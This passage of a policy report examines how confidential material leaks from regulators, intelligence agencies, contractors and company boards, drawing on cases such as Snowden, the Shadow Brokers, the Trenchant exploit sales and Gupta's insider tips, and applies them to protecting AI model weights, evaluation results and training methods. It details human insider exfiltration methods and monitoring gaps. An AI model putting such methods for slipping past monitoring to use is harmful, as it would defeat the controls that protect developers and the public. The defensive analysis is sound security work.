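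The industry wants stronger protections. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that files normally stay on systems the bank controls, which can record each viewing and block copying, and that banks share some information with regulators only in conversation. The most sensitive items, including penetration test results and detailed network diagrams, would never leave the bank. SIFMA has an interest in these limits, because examiners who see less have less to criticise. The 2025 letter likewise asked for both fewer and safer examinations.

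If the evidence stays with the bank, an examiner may later struggle to prove that the bank ignored a warning, because a record on the bank's own computers is weak proof of what the examiner was shown. The bank's log of viewings would also reveal what the examiner was interested in. A regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then prove which version it had read without storing the contents.

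### Vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had seen documents from their application for approval of a COVID-19 vaccine, and Moderna said the same of documents from its early talks with the agency. The companies' own systems were not involved. The companies had sent the files because they could not sell a vaccine in the EU without the agency's assessment.

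The OCC's intruder is not known to have published anything, but the vaccine files stolen from the European Medicines Agency began to appear online in January 2021. The European agency said that they included internal emails from November 2020 about its assessment of the vaccines, and that the perpetrators had altered some of them before publication in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Russian and Chinese spies had carried out separate break-ins, but the agency did not confirm this.

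A regulator's files contain its doubts as well as companies' secrets. The leaked emails showed officials doing their job by asking Pfizer hard questions about the quality of some batches. The agency approved the vaccine in December after saying that the company had answered those questions. An outsider who saw only the questions could easily mistake them for the agency's conclusions. Correcting an altered document is also awkward, because the simplest way is to publish the confidential original.

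### Why one recipient holds so many secrets

Regulators collect secrets from every firm they supervise, so a thief can gain more from their computers than from those of most single firms. The trade associations called federal agencies "concentrated repositories of sensitive information on multiple regulated entities".

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a secret through its own systems, and that its regulator, which holds a copy, has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. If the company spends heavily and halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 5.5%, because most of the risk comes from the regulator's systems, which the company cannot repair.

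Sharing a regulator also makes companies more likely to lose their secrets in the same year. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of losing their secrets in a given year, all five would lose them at once about once in ten billion years. If all five report to the regulator in the example, this happens about once in twenty years.

A company has to trust that the regulator inspecting its security is itself secure. The trade associations proposed that bank examiners also test their own agency's defences. The OCC has since begun to align its internal controls with the programme its examiners use on banks.

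In 2025 an inspector general found that another US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, did not properly limit who could see confidential information from the firms it supervised. A later report called the bureau's security programme "no longer effective", according to American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective:' OIG says*. The bureau's chief information officer replied that many of the faults were low-risk and that the bureau had had no major incident in 2025.

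### The same breach at an AI regulator

An office that oversees AI developers would hold similar papers. The table sets them beside their nearest equivalents in banking:

| What an AI regulator might hold | Nearest equivalent at the OCC | How long it would help a thief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Examination findings | Until newer models make the results irrelevant |
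| Descriptions of how a developer guards its weights | Network diagrams and security reports | Until the developer rebuilds its defences |
| Unrepaired security faults | Vulnerability assessments | Until the developer repairs them |
| A copy of the weights | A bank's own software models | As long as anyone wants to run the model |

The first three are documents, and a breach like the OCC's would expose them. Repairs would eventually make a stolen fault list useless, but an intruder who reads the mail for 21 months gets each new list as it arrives. The intruder would also see the developer's reports of break-ins to its own systems. If the same group had carried out one of those break-ins, it would learn that the developer had noticed, and perhaps which of the group's methods had led to its detection.

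The weights would be at risk only if the regulator held a copy, which no published testing arrangement now requires. A frontier model is too large to email in practice, since a two-terabyte file split into 25-megabyte attachments would fill 80,000 messages. A copy would more plausibly be held on a file transfer system or in a government data centre. There is a precedent in banking, where SIFMA lists AI models and the data behind them among the things that regulators request, sometimes by upload or email. Banks' models are generally far smaller and less dangerous than a frontier developer's, but a request for frontier weights would be of the same kind.

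AI regulators have an advantage over the OCC, which has about two examiners for each institution it supervises, because there are few frontier developers. CAISI has agreements with only five, so its staff could read the most sensitive files at each company's offices without much travel. They could keep their conclusions and the files' digital fingerprints, and leave the lists of unrepaired faults at the company.

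## Secret hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency

An AI regulator can leave the most dangerous secrets on a developer's premises, but an intelligence service that runs a model on a classified network needs the weights on that network. The closest precedent for holding weights this way is the National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of hacking tools. The NSA's director now decides which frontier models fall under the June 2026 order.

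The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. Many of the programs it uses are exploits, which take advantage of flaws in software. The most valuable ones rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Like model weights, exploits take skilled people a lot of time and money to make, are kept secret, and work for anyone who copies the file.

### Snowden's ten months of copying

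Edward Snowden worked at the NSA for private contractors. From the spring of 2012, Dell employed him as a systems administrator at the agency's site in Hawaii. The job gave him privileged access, meaning more control over the systems than ordinary users have. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass download to 12 July 2012. By the time he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, he had copied more than 1.5 million classified documents.

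The committee found that Snowden did not need advanced computer skills. He began with two ordinary bulk-download programs that the agency kept on its networks for administrators' normal work. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and asked several colleagues for their login details. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned. The volume of copying did not trigger an alert, because Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

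Vetting had failed to flag him too. In 2010 the CIA, his former employer, refused him access to its information because of an entry in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the same database in 2009, about three weeks too early to see the entry. A company that re-examined his background in 2011 found nothing against him, but its investigators never tried to speak to his supervisors at the CIA.

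The committee named three fairly simple measures that would have greatly reduced what he took, or stopped him altogether. The agency could have detected misuse of the downloading programs, disabled portable drives and discs on the machines of people who did not need them, and required a second person whenever anyone moved data onto a portable drive or disc.

The committee's wider judgements are more open to dispute. It concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy and that Snowden was not a whistleblower. It did not interview him or his colleagues, but relied on officials who had read the interviews with them. A commentary from The Century Foundation, an American think tank, called the published summary one-sided. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone. He faces criminal charges in the United States but has lived in Russia since June 2013, so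 no court has tested either account. The dispute is mostly about his motives and the harm he did. There is much less disagreement about how he copied the files, because the agency later reconstructed his method.

### What the agency promised, and the audit of 2016

In June 2013 the agency began a programme of reforms called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures. The agency promised to reduce the number of privileged users, to let people into data centres and machine rooms only in pairs, and to cut the number of data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move data with removable media such as portable drives. The director set a deadline of June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures.

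Congress asked for an independent check, so the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures, those whose failure seemed most dangerous, at four sites between January and July 2016. The published audit is heavily redacted, but its main findings are readable.

| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model for system administration | Done | Tiers of access, matched to each person's tasks |
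| A count of systems administrators | Done | The agency had counted them and removed privileges from people who did not need them |
| Entry to data centres in pairs | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
| A second login step for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk users still logged in without it |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done | Incomplete oversight of their activities |
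| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively done | The number had risen |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively done | The number had risen |

The agency had reported the last two measures as complete. Before the breach, it did not know how many privileged users it had, and the figure it gave the Director of National Intelligence in June 2013 came from a hand-kept spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. It then withdrew privileges from some users, made them apply again, and counted the result as a reduction. After that, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

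The agency had a similar problem with its data transfer agents, because its list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In early 2014 it required everyone who wanted to be an agent to apply, and received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents. It called this a reduction and marked the measure as complete, but kept approving more agents over the following year.

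The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. They reported that the agency's deputy chief information officer repeatedly said the agency had prioritized taking action over assessing specific risks. For some measures, officials wrote the internal report after declaring the measure complete.

Agency officials replied that they had acted in a hurry because the danger was urgent, that nobody could eliminate insider risk, and that their progress was "a good news story". They agreed with all the recommendations, though the auditors thought some of the replies too vague. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a summary written after the government declassified the audit, credits the agency with reducing its number of systems administrators, but the wider group of privileged users grew. The auditors chose the seven measures by judgement, not at random, so their results are not a fair guide to the other 33.

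A developer that hands weights to an agency should expect similar assurances. It could ask for a list of everyone who can copy the file now and another list a year later. The agency would need both to show that fewer people could copy it.

### Martin's house and car

The inspector general's office issued its audit on 29 August 2016. Two days earlier the FBI had arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking secret material home since the late 1990s, including throughout the three years of the reforms.

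Martin worked for at least seven companies between 1993 and 2016, and they assigned him to several government agencies, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He held clearances up to the highest levels, and he took paper and digital files and kept them in his home and car. His last employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, had also employed Snowden. In July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison after he pleaded guilty to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information.

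Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof that the contractor had shared the material with anyone. The judge saw no evidence that he had meant to pass it on, according to the German broadcaster DW. But the government often has to treat stolen files as compromised whether or not a foreign service has seen them, and may have to change or abandon the programmes they describe. A developer that found its weights in a former evaluator's garage would have the same problem, because it could not prove that nobody else had copied them.

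TheBlaze's *Former NSA contractor gets 9 years for stealing top secret documents*, which credits the Associated Press, reports that Martin took 50 terabytes of data, only some of it classified. That is 25 times the size of a two-terabyte weights file. Spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about 7 gigabytes a day, a rate at which taking the weights file would require a little under ten months. Martin surely did not work at an even pace, but the calculation shows that a patient thief with a legitimate reason to be in the building does not need one enormous transfer.

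Nghia Pho, a permanent NSA employee, also took large amounts of highly classified information home and kept it there, and a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison for it, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*.

### The Shadow Brokers

Two weeks before Martin's arrest, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's tools. The first release was 234 megabytes, according to Popular Science's *Who Hacked The NSA?* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that it contained exploits for firewalls and other network equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec. Some of the names matched programs in the documents Snowden had leaked, which was one reason to think the files were genuine.

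The group offered another batch of files for auction and asked for at least one million bitcoin. It boasted in broken English that the files were better than Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. *Ghost hackers*, a 2026 TechCrunch article, says the auction was probably a ruse, because the group later gave many of the tools away. It describes the case as unsolved.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. The latest changes to the first batch dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened about three years before it became public. Some experts told Fortune that the group had probably found the tools on a compromised computer rather than by breaking into the agency itself. Prosecutors did not accuse Martin of being the source, though the date of his arrest might suggest it, and the group kept publishing while he was in custody.

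The security expert Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, argued that a state was responsible. Criminals, he reasoned, would have used the tools to make money rather than give them away. He thought Israel and France could have stolen them but would not have risked America's anger by publishing them, and that Iran and North Korea probably lacked the skill. This argument by elimination depends on guesses about what each suspect would want. The evidence that would settle the question, such as the agency's own records of where the files had been, is not public.

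### How a stolen tool became WannaCry

In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

On 12 May, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry began to spread around the world, scrambling the files on computers and demanding payment to restore them. Such ransomware usually needs somebody to open a malicious attachment, but WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers on its own. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments. The United States government later blamed North Korea.

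Schneier pointed out that WannaCry was written after the Shadow Brokers had made the flaw public. If the attribution is right, a country that he thought probably could not have stolen the tool was using it within a month. The NSA had already done the hard part, which was finding the flaw and writing code that exploited it reliably. Stolen weights would likewise give the developer's work to people who could not have trained the model themselves.

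### The executive who ran the inquiry into his own thefts

In the next case, the tools came from a supplier, Trenchant, which is owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits and sells them only to the United States government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to the newsletter writer Uren (2025). He then joined one of the companies that became Trenchant, and was appointed Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

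By then he had been selling its secrets for two and a half years. The journalist Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that he contacted a Russian broker called Operation Zero in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each tool, with an advance and further payments for as long as the tool kept working. His last sale was in June 2025. He was promised more than $4 million in all and received at least $1.3 million in cryptocurrency.

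Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied files onto a portable hard drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices and carried them out without setting off an alarm. The air gap was meant to keep outsiders out, and nothing suggests that it failed to do so. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that one of Williams's lawyers said he had access to all of Trenchant's products and sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm.

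Trenchant learned in October 2024, the month of Williams's promotion, that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. It opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry found no break-in, but it did find that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee on a video call, and the company later dismissed the man. The man told TechCrunch he had learned from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits, which he denied. Zetter raises the possibility that Williams was shifting the blame, but the court papers do not address it.

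Williams kept selling while the FBI investigated. He signed a $500,000 contract in June 2025 and spoke to agents soon afterwards. He told them that someone with access had most likely copied the files to a portable device, which is what he had done. When agents later confronted him with the evidence, he confessed.

On 29 October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, covering eight components. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. Zetter could not establish how they calculated this figure, though Williams had given the FBI the same estimate for at least two of the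 tools.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the buyer, Operation Zero, on the day Williams was sentenced, and said the firm had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had kept selling even after he saw a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold.

*L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, March 2026) reported that L3Harris had probably built Coruna, a set of iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies and Chinese criminals. It is unclear how the tools reached these groups (Help Net Security, *Coruna*, 2026), and nobody has publicly shown that Williams supplied them.

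Trenchant's customers, including governments, had trusted a partner whose most senior manager was the thief. His intelligence background would have reassured anyone who vetted him. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the head of an evaluation team or a government testing programme turned dishonest, because that person can often see everything and is the first to hear of any suspicion. One inexpensive safeguard is to bar anyone who had access to the missing material from supervising the inquiry into its loss.

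Williams accepted contracts worth about $4 million for eight tools, a small part of what he admitted the thefts had cost his employer. Someone who steals for money doesn't set the price by what the secret cost to make, so a foreign service that wanted a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train might need to offer one insider far less.

### Where weights differ from hacking tools

Size is the most obvious difference. The Shadow Brokers' first release would take about 19 seconds to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, while a two-terabyte weights file would take about 44 hours. Defenders who watch the network would have much longer to notice the larger transfer. The size of the file doesn't protect against the method Williams used, because a two-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. The reforms that the NSA struggled with most, having fewer privileged users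 and letting fewer people use removable media, are therefore among the most important for weights on a government network.

Unlike a stolen exploit, a frontier model cannot run on an ordinary laptop. A thief would need at least ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold a two-terabyte model, or three if the model were quantised to a quarter of its size. This would shut out most hobbyists, so fewer people could probably use publicly released frontier weights than could use EternalBlue. A government or a rich criminal group could easily buy or rent the chips, though renting would leave records with the company that owns the machines, and copying an exploit leaves no such records.

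A software update can also disable a stolen exploit, but not stolen weights. EternalBlue no longer worked on computers once Microsoft's customers had installed its patch, and Operation Zero paid Williams partly to keep his tools working after such changes. A stolen model loses value only as better ones become available, so a thief who waited three years, as the Shadow Brokers may have done, would probably have an unremarkable model. Until then, the model could keep finding new flaws as old ones were fixed.

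The theft of an exploit is more likely to be discovered than the theft of model weights, because people who use an exploit attack somebody, and the victim may find the code. Trenchant learned of its loss because a component was on sale. If a foreign intelligence service ran stolen weights in private, the developer would have nothing to find.

Copying model weights is in one respect easier to detect than copying documents or hacking tools. Analysts and engineers have ordinary reasons to open documents and tools, and Snowden's copying looked like part of his job. Hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to copy a whole weights file, so an alarm on any attempt would rarely go off, and guards could investigate every alarm. The exceptions are the administrators who install, update and back up the model. They have the kind of access Snowden had, and two-person authorisation, which a later section examines,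 matters most for them.

On a classified network, however, the developer would not see the alarm. The developer would depend on the agency to set it up and to assign someone who does not work for the person copying the file to answer it.

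## Directors and the confidential matters a board hears

A company's directors do not have to work with the weights file, as some administrators do. Directors appoint the chief executive, approve large spending and check that managers are running the company properly. Under the White House accord, a committee of independent directors at each company that signed will also receive the safety auditors' reports. Most independent directors work part time and have other jobs, and many sit on other boards.

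### What a director needs to know

A director approving a model's release needs to know what serious harm it could help someone do, how staff and outside evaluators tested it, and where they disagreed. The safety committee also needs a list of failed controls, with the person responsible for each repair and its due date. It should hear about break-ins and near-misses, and whether safety teams received the money and computing power managers promised them.

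The weights would add nothing to what a board hears. A two-terabyte file with two bytes per weight holds a trillion numbers, and a director could not learn from reading them whether the model was safe. A director who wants to see how the model behaves can question it through an ordinary account. The main exception is a director who is also a senior engineer at the company, whose access to the weights comes with the engineering job.

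A board's secrets are therefore mostly facts that one person can tell another, and the best-documented theft of that kind took place by telephone.

### Rajat Gupta's calls to Galleon

In 2008 Rajat Gupta, a former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, was a director of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. His friend Raj Rajaratnam ran Galleon, a group of hedge funds. On 23 September, during the financial crisis, Goldman's board met by phone to approve a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett, which the bank planned to announce after the stock market closed at 4 p.m.

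Gupta joined the call from a conference room at McKinsey's New York office and left it at 3:53 p.m., according to *USA v. Gupta* (2014), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction. About a minute later, his assistant called Rajaratnam's direct line and connected it to the conference room for 30 to 35 seconds. Rajaratnam immediately told two colleagues to buy Goldman shares. They bought 267,200 in the last few minutes of trading, for more than $33 million. Goldman announced the investment at about 6 p.m., its share price rose by nearly 7% the next morning, and Galleon made more than $1 million.

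On 23 October Goldman's managers told the directors, again by phone, that the bank was heading for its first quarterly loss since it became a public company. Gupta left that call at 4:49 p.m., and a minute later another call began from his home office to Rajaratnam, lasting about twelve and a half minutes. Rajaratnam began selling at 9:31 the next morning, a minute after the market opened. Goldman did not announce the loss until 16 December, and the government calculated that Rajaratnam had avoided losses of more than $3.8 million.

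Nobody recorded either tip, and all the evidence that Gupta had passed on information was circumstantial. Prosecutors used phone records, the times of the trades, testimony from Galleon and Goldman employees, and government wiretaps of Rajaratnam's mobile phone. On the day Rajaratnam sold the shares, he told a colleague in Singapore that he had heard about the loss "from somebody who's on the Board of Goldman Sachs". Gupta spoke in only one recorded call, in July 2008, when he told Rajaratnam that the board had discussed buying a bank or an insurance company. Directors were not supposed to reveal even whether the board had discussed a subject.

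Gupta's lawyers called character witnesses. His daughter testified that her father believed Rajaratnam had cheated him over an investment, which would have given Gupta little reason to help Rajaratnam. The defence also wanted to show that Rajaratnam had a different source inside Goldman, but the judge limited that evidence.

In June 2012, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Gupta of conspiracy and three counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on two other counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman Of Consulting Firm And Board Director, Rajat Gupta, Sentenced* (2012). DW's *Insider trading conviction* reported that prosecutors wanted ten years in prison and the defence asked for community service. In October the judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $5 million fine, and later ordered him to pay about $6.2 million in restitution. The Second Circuit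 upheld the conviction in March 2014.

Investigators found the leak while looking into insider trading at Galleon, and they could prove it because each tip led to timestamped trades. A director who described a new training method to a rival AI company would leave no such record. The rival's next model would be somewhat better, and the rival could say its own researchers had devised the method.

### The break-in at Directors Desk

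Gupta chose to pass on what he knew, but a board can also lose its secrets through a supplier. Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, ran a website called Directors Desk, where the boards of other companies shared confidential papers. In October 2010 a routine scan found suspicious files on its servers. The Justice Department asked Nasdaq to keep quiet until at least 14 February 2011, and customers learned of the break-in only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it earlier that month. Nasdaq said then that it had no evidence the intruders had reached customers' information.

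The investigators' view was less reassuring. Charette (2011), in *Nasdaq breach allowed hackers to spy on confidential company board info*, summarised a Reuters report that the intruders had installed software that let them monitor activity on Directors Desk. They spied on scores of directors who logged in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nasdaq breach allowed hackers to spy on company directors*. Nobody knew how long the software had been there. Nasdaq said it spent nearly a billion dollars a year on information security, but investigators thought its basic precautions were poor, according to eWeek's *Nasdaq Security Hygiene Was Lacking, Investigators Found*.

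It remained in dispute whether the intruders took anything. In 2014 a Nasdaq spokesman said there was no evidence that data had left Directors Desk, according to Quartz's *Nasdaq's computers were hacked*. This is consistent with the Reuters account, because an intruder who can watch a director read a paper learns its contents without taking a copy, and poor records might not show whether a copy was taken. Investigators also could not tell whether the software was meant to steal information or disrupt Nasdaq. Quartz reported that most of the evidence pointed to Russia, but that no one was sure.

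In 2013 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with hacking Nasdaq servers between 2008 and 2010, according to a Justice Department press release. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by the Daily Maverick, that the charges had nothing to do with the Directors Desk attack, though the dates make the two cases easy to confuse.

A frontier developer's board may well use a service of this kind. The papers stored there would include auditors' reports and lists of failed controls, and an intruder could read them without a director's help.

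### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

People also discuss things they would not write down. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms, plugged into a USB port behind the television. The FBI arrested an engineer at the company on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

The details come from the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He had also used a software tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI, which has fired him, said he had planted the recorder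 a few days before it was found, and that the company had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The charge is an allegation, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. He was an employee, not a director or an outside inspector. The case is relevant here because, if the charge is true, someone inside a leading AI company thought recording its meetings was worth the risk of prison. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers took the case as a reason to limit employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. But according to the FBI, the engineer was already barred from the room, so a stricter list of who may use it would not have stopped him.

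### What a conversation can give away

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the ideas behind the models. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that makes an AI system better or cheaper, such as a new way of training a model, improving it after training, or running it on fewer chips. The study draws on the judgement of 20 experts, mostly in security.

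These ideas lack the protection that size gives the weights. Some of the most important are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, Gupta's September call had time for about 80 words, enough to outline many technical ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list slideshows for a company's leaders among the places where insights are kept.

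They list 44 ways of stealing insights, six of which do not appear in RAND's study of weights. Five of the six need no access to the company's computers: hiding a recorder indoors, watching or listening from outside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a person out in friendly conversation, and learning from former employees. They cite a 2016 experiment in which testers at 46 companies tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around the office, and succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. Fewer people pass through boardrooms than offices, but directors also read board papers on trains and in hotels.

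An insight can be worth a lot to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned of one method that halved its training costs would gain as much as the whole field typically gained in eight months. It would save $100 million on a $200 million training run, and it could use the method again for its next model. If a board hears that a $50 million experiment did not work, a rival that finds out can also avoid spending the same money.

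A stolen method for training a model from scratch is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a leak would mostly benefit large AI companies and governments. A smaller thief could still sell the method to one of them. Methods for improving a finished model take fewer resources to apply, so a small team could use one to make a freely available model more capable. A stolen method stops giving an advantage once other researchers find the same method or a better one, which takes weeks for some methods and years for others.

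Someone trying to steal the weights would listen for details such as the model's architecture, an audit finding that an alarm does not work, or the date the weights will move between data centres, when they may be easier to reach. A safety committee has good reason to discuss the alarm but rarely needs to hear about the architecture.

### Controls on papers and meetings

The table gives a rough judgement of whether the usual precautions would have helped in the three cases.

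| Control | Gupta's calls | Directors Desk | OpenAI's recorder, if the charge is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading room | No | Yes, for papers kept only there | Partly, because people reading are silent |
| Numbered papers | No | No | No |
| Managed devices | No | Probably not, because the malware was on Nasdaq's servers | No |
| Searches of meeting rooms | No | No | Yes |
| Conflict checks | Possibly | No | No |
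| Briefing without technical detail | No, because the news itself was the secret | Partly | Partly |
| Removal of access on resignation | No | No | No |

A reading room is a supervised place where directors read a paper, without their phones, and leave it behind. The best evidence for reading rooms comes from the OCC break-in. Some banks stopped sending copies of their files afterwards, but examiners could still read the files inside those banks. Directors would find it harder to do their reading, though. An hour with a 200-page audit before the meeting may not be enough to understand it.

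Numbering each copy of a board paper and recording who has it makes directors more careful and helps trace a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling, watermarking and tracking documents, and printing as few as possible, at their third security level, the first meant to withstand insiders. A mark can't bring back a leaked copy, just as the watermark in Mistral's leaked model couldn't, and it doesn't help when a director repeats the contents aloud. At the fourth level they add "canary traps", deliberately false details that reveal a leaker when they turn up elsewhere. A company could vary the wording of each director's copy, but it should not give directors false facts, because the board will base decisions on them.

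A managed device is a laptop or phone that the company sets up, monitors and can wipe if it goes missing. RAND's experts recommend managing mobile devices centrally at the second security level and banning personal devices from AI research at the third. This advice rests mostly on their judgement, though the theft of METR's key from a researcher's personal server supports it. A director who sits on four boards may not want to carry four laptops and might forward a paper to a private email account instead. Managing a laptop also does not give the company control over the room where a director uses it. Gupta took one of the Goldman calls at another company's office.

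Searching meeting rooms is cheap, and a camera at the door discourages people from coming back. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device hidden in it, and nobody found the device until 1952. OpenAI, by contrast, says it found its recorder within days. Experts with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that soundproofed or shielded rooms, which cost more, were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against hostile states.

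Conflict checks look for outside interests that could tempt a director. Gupta had invested several million dollars in Galleon's funds, held a pass to its New York offices and helped it look for investors. Early in 2008 he also became chairman of Galleon International, one of its funds, with a 15% stake. A check that uncovered all this would have given Goldman good grounds to make him choose between Goldman's board and Galleon. Leaving the room for some items would not have been enough, because Galleon traded Goldman's shares and almost anything important that a board hears can move the share price. An AI developer should likewise ask its directors about investments in rival developers, chip makers and funds that own parts of several AI companies, though a dishonest director can lie on a questionnaire.

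Briefing directors without technical detail means telling them the results but not the methods. They might learn that a monitoring system missed four of twenty staged thefts and that the repair is due on 1 March, but not which four it missed or how the testers carried them out. The experts agreed strongly on the underlying principle of dividing up information so that few people know everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider simple need-to-know rules a cheap measure that most developers could adopt quickly.

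The risk of a leak also rises with the number of people who see a paper. If twelve directors each have two assistants who handle their documents, 36 people can leak it. Using the first section's invented 0.5% yearly chance of compromise for each person, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.995^36, or about 17%. If only a four-member committee reads the paper, without assistants, the chance is about 2%.

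When a director resigns, the company can close their account on the board's document service, collect their laptop and papers, and cancel their standing invitations to meetings on the same day, but the director will still remember what they learned. The experts rated former employees a feasible source of secrets even for amateur attackers, and a former director may know more than most of them. The company can remind departing directors which matters remain confidential, and could ask directors on appointment to agree to wait before joining a rival's board. After an eight-month wait, some secrets would no longer be sensitive, but others still would be.

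### Why a board kept in the dark cannot oversee

Many of these controls make it harder for directors to get information, and the managers who would run them are the ones directors are supposed to oversee. A chief executive who does not want to discuss a failed test could call it too sensitive for the board.

The earlier cases suggest that a board can be misled if it hears only from those it oversees. A board that received only the NSA's account of its reforms would have believed that the number of people with special privileges had fallen, when it had risen. A Trenchant director who heard about the inquiry into the stolen tools only from Peter Williams, who had stolen them, would have had no reason to suspect him.

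An accurate summary can still mislead a board. METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating of the risk from its models mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. If directors heard only that an outside evaluator had confirmed the rating, they would not know that the risk could rise with the next model. Including METR's reason would take one sentence and help a thief very little, so security does not justify leaving it out.

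Directors do need detail on some questions, especially when staff and evaluators disagree about whether a control works. They can then read the full test report on the company's premises, or send their own adviser who understands it. To stop managers from using secrecy as an excuse to withhold information, the committee's chair could decide what is too sensitive to circulate, and the company could record every request for information it refuses. Auditors and employees with complaints should be able to speak to the committee without managers in the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their security measures from the second level upwards.

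The developer still has to trust somebody with the list of broken alarms. If only a small committee sees the list, its members need enough time and technical knowledge to use it, which is a lot to ask of people doing a part-time job. The other directors will vote on a release knowing less than the committee, so they have to be able to ask its members why they are satisfied.

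## Inspection lists taken from an audit regulator to KPMG

The board committees that AI companies are setting up will depend on outside auditors, who have other clients, former employers and perhaps future ones. Financial auditing has the same problem. Public companies in the United States must have an independent accounting firm check their accounts, and in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the firms' work. The board inspects some of each firm's audits for faults. It keeps its selection method secret and does not tell the firm early which audits it will inspect, because the firm could then tidy up those audits and neglect the rest.

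KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had a poor record in the board's inspections. Inspectors found faults in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The firm made improving its inspection results a priority and hired someone who knew how the inspectors worked.

### From the regulator to the firm

The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, but the findings do not bind the individuals named there.

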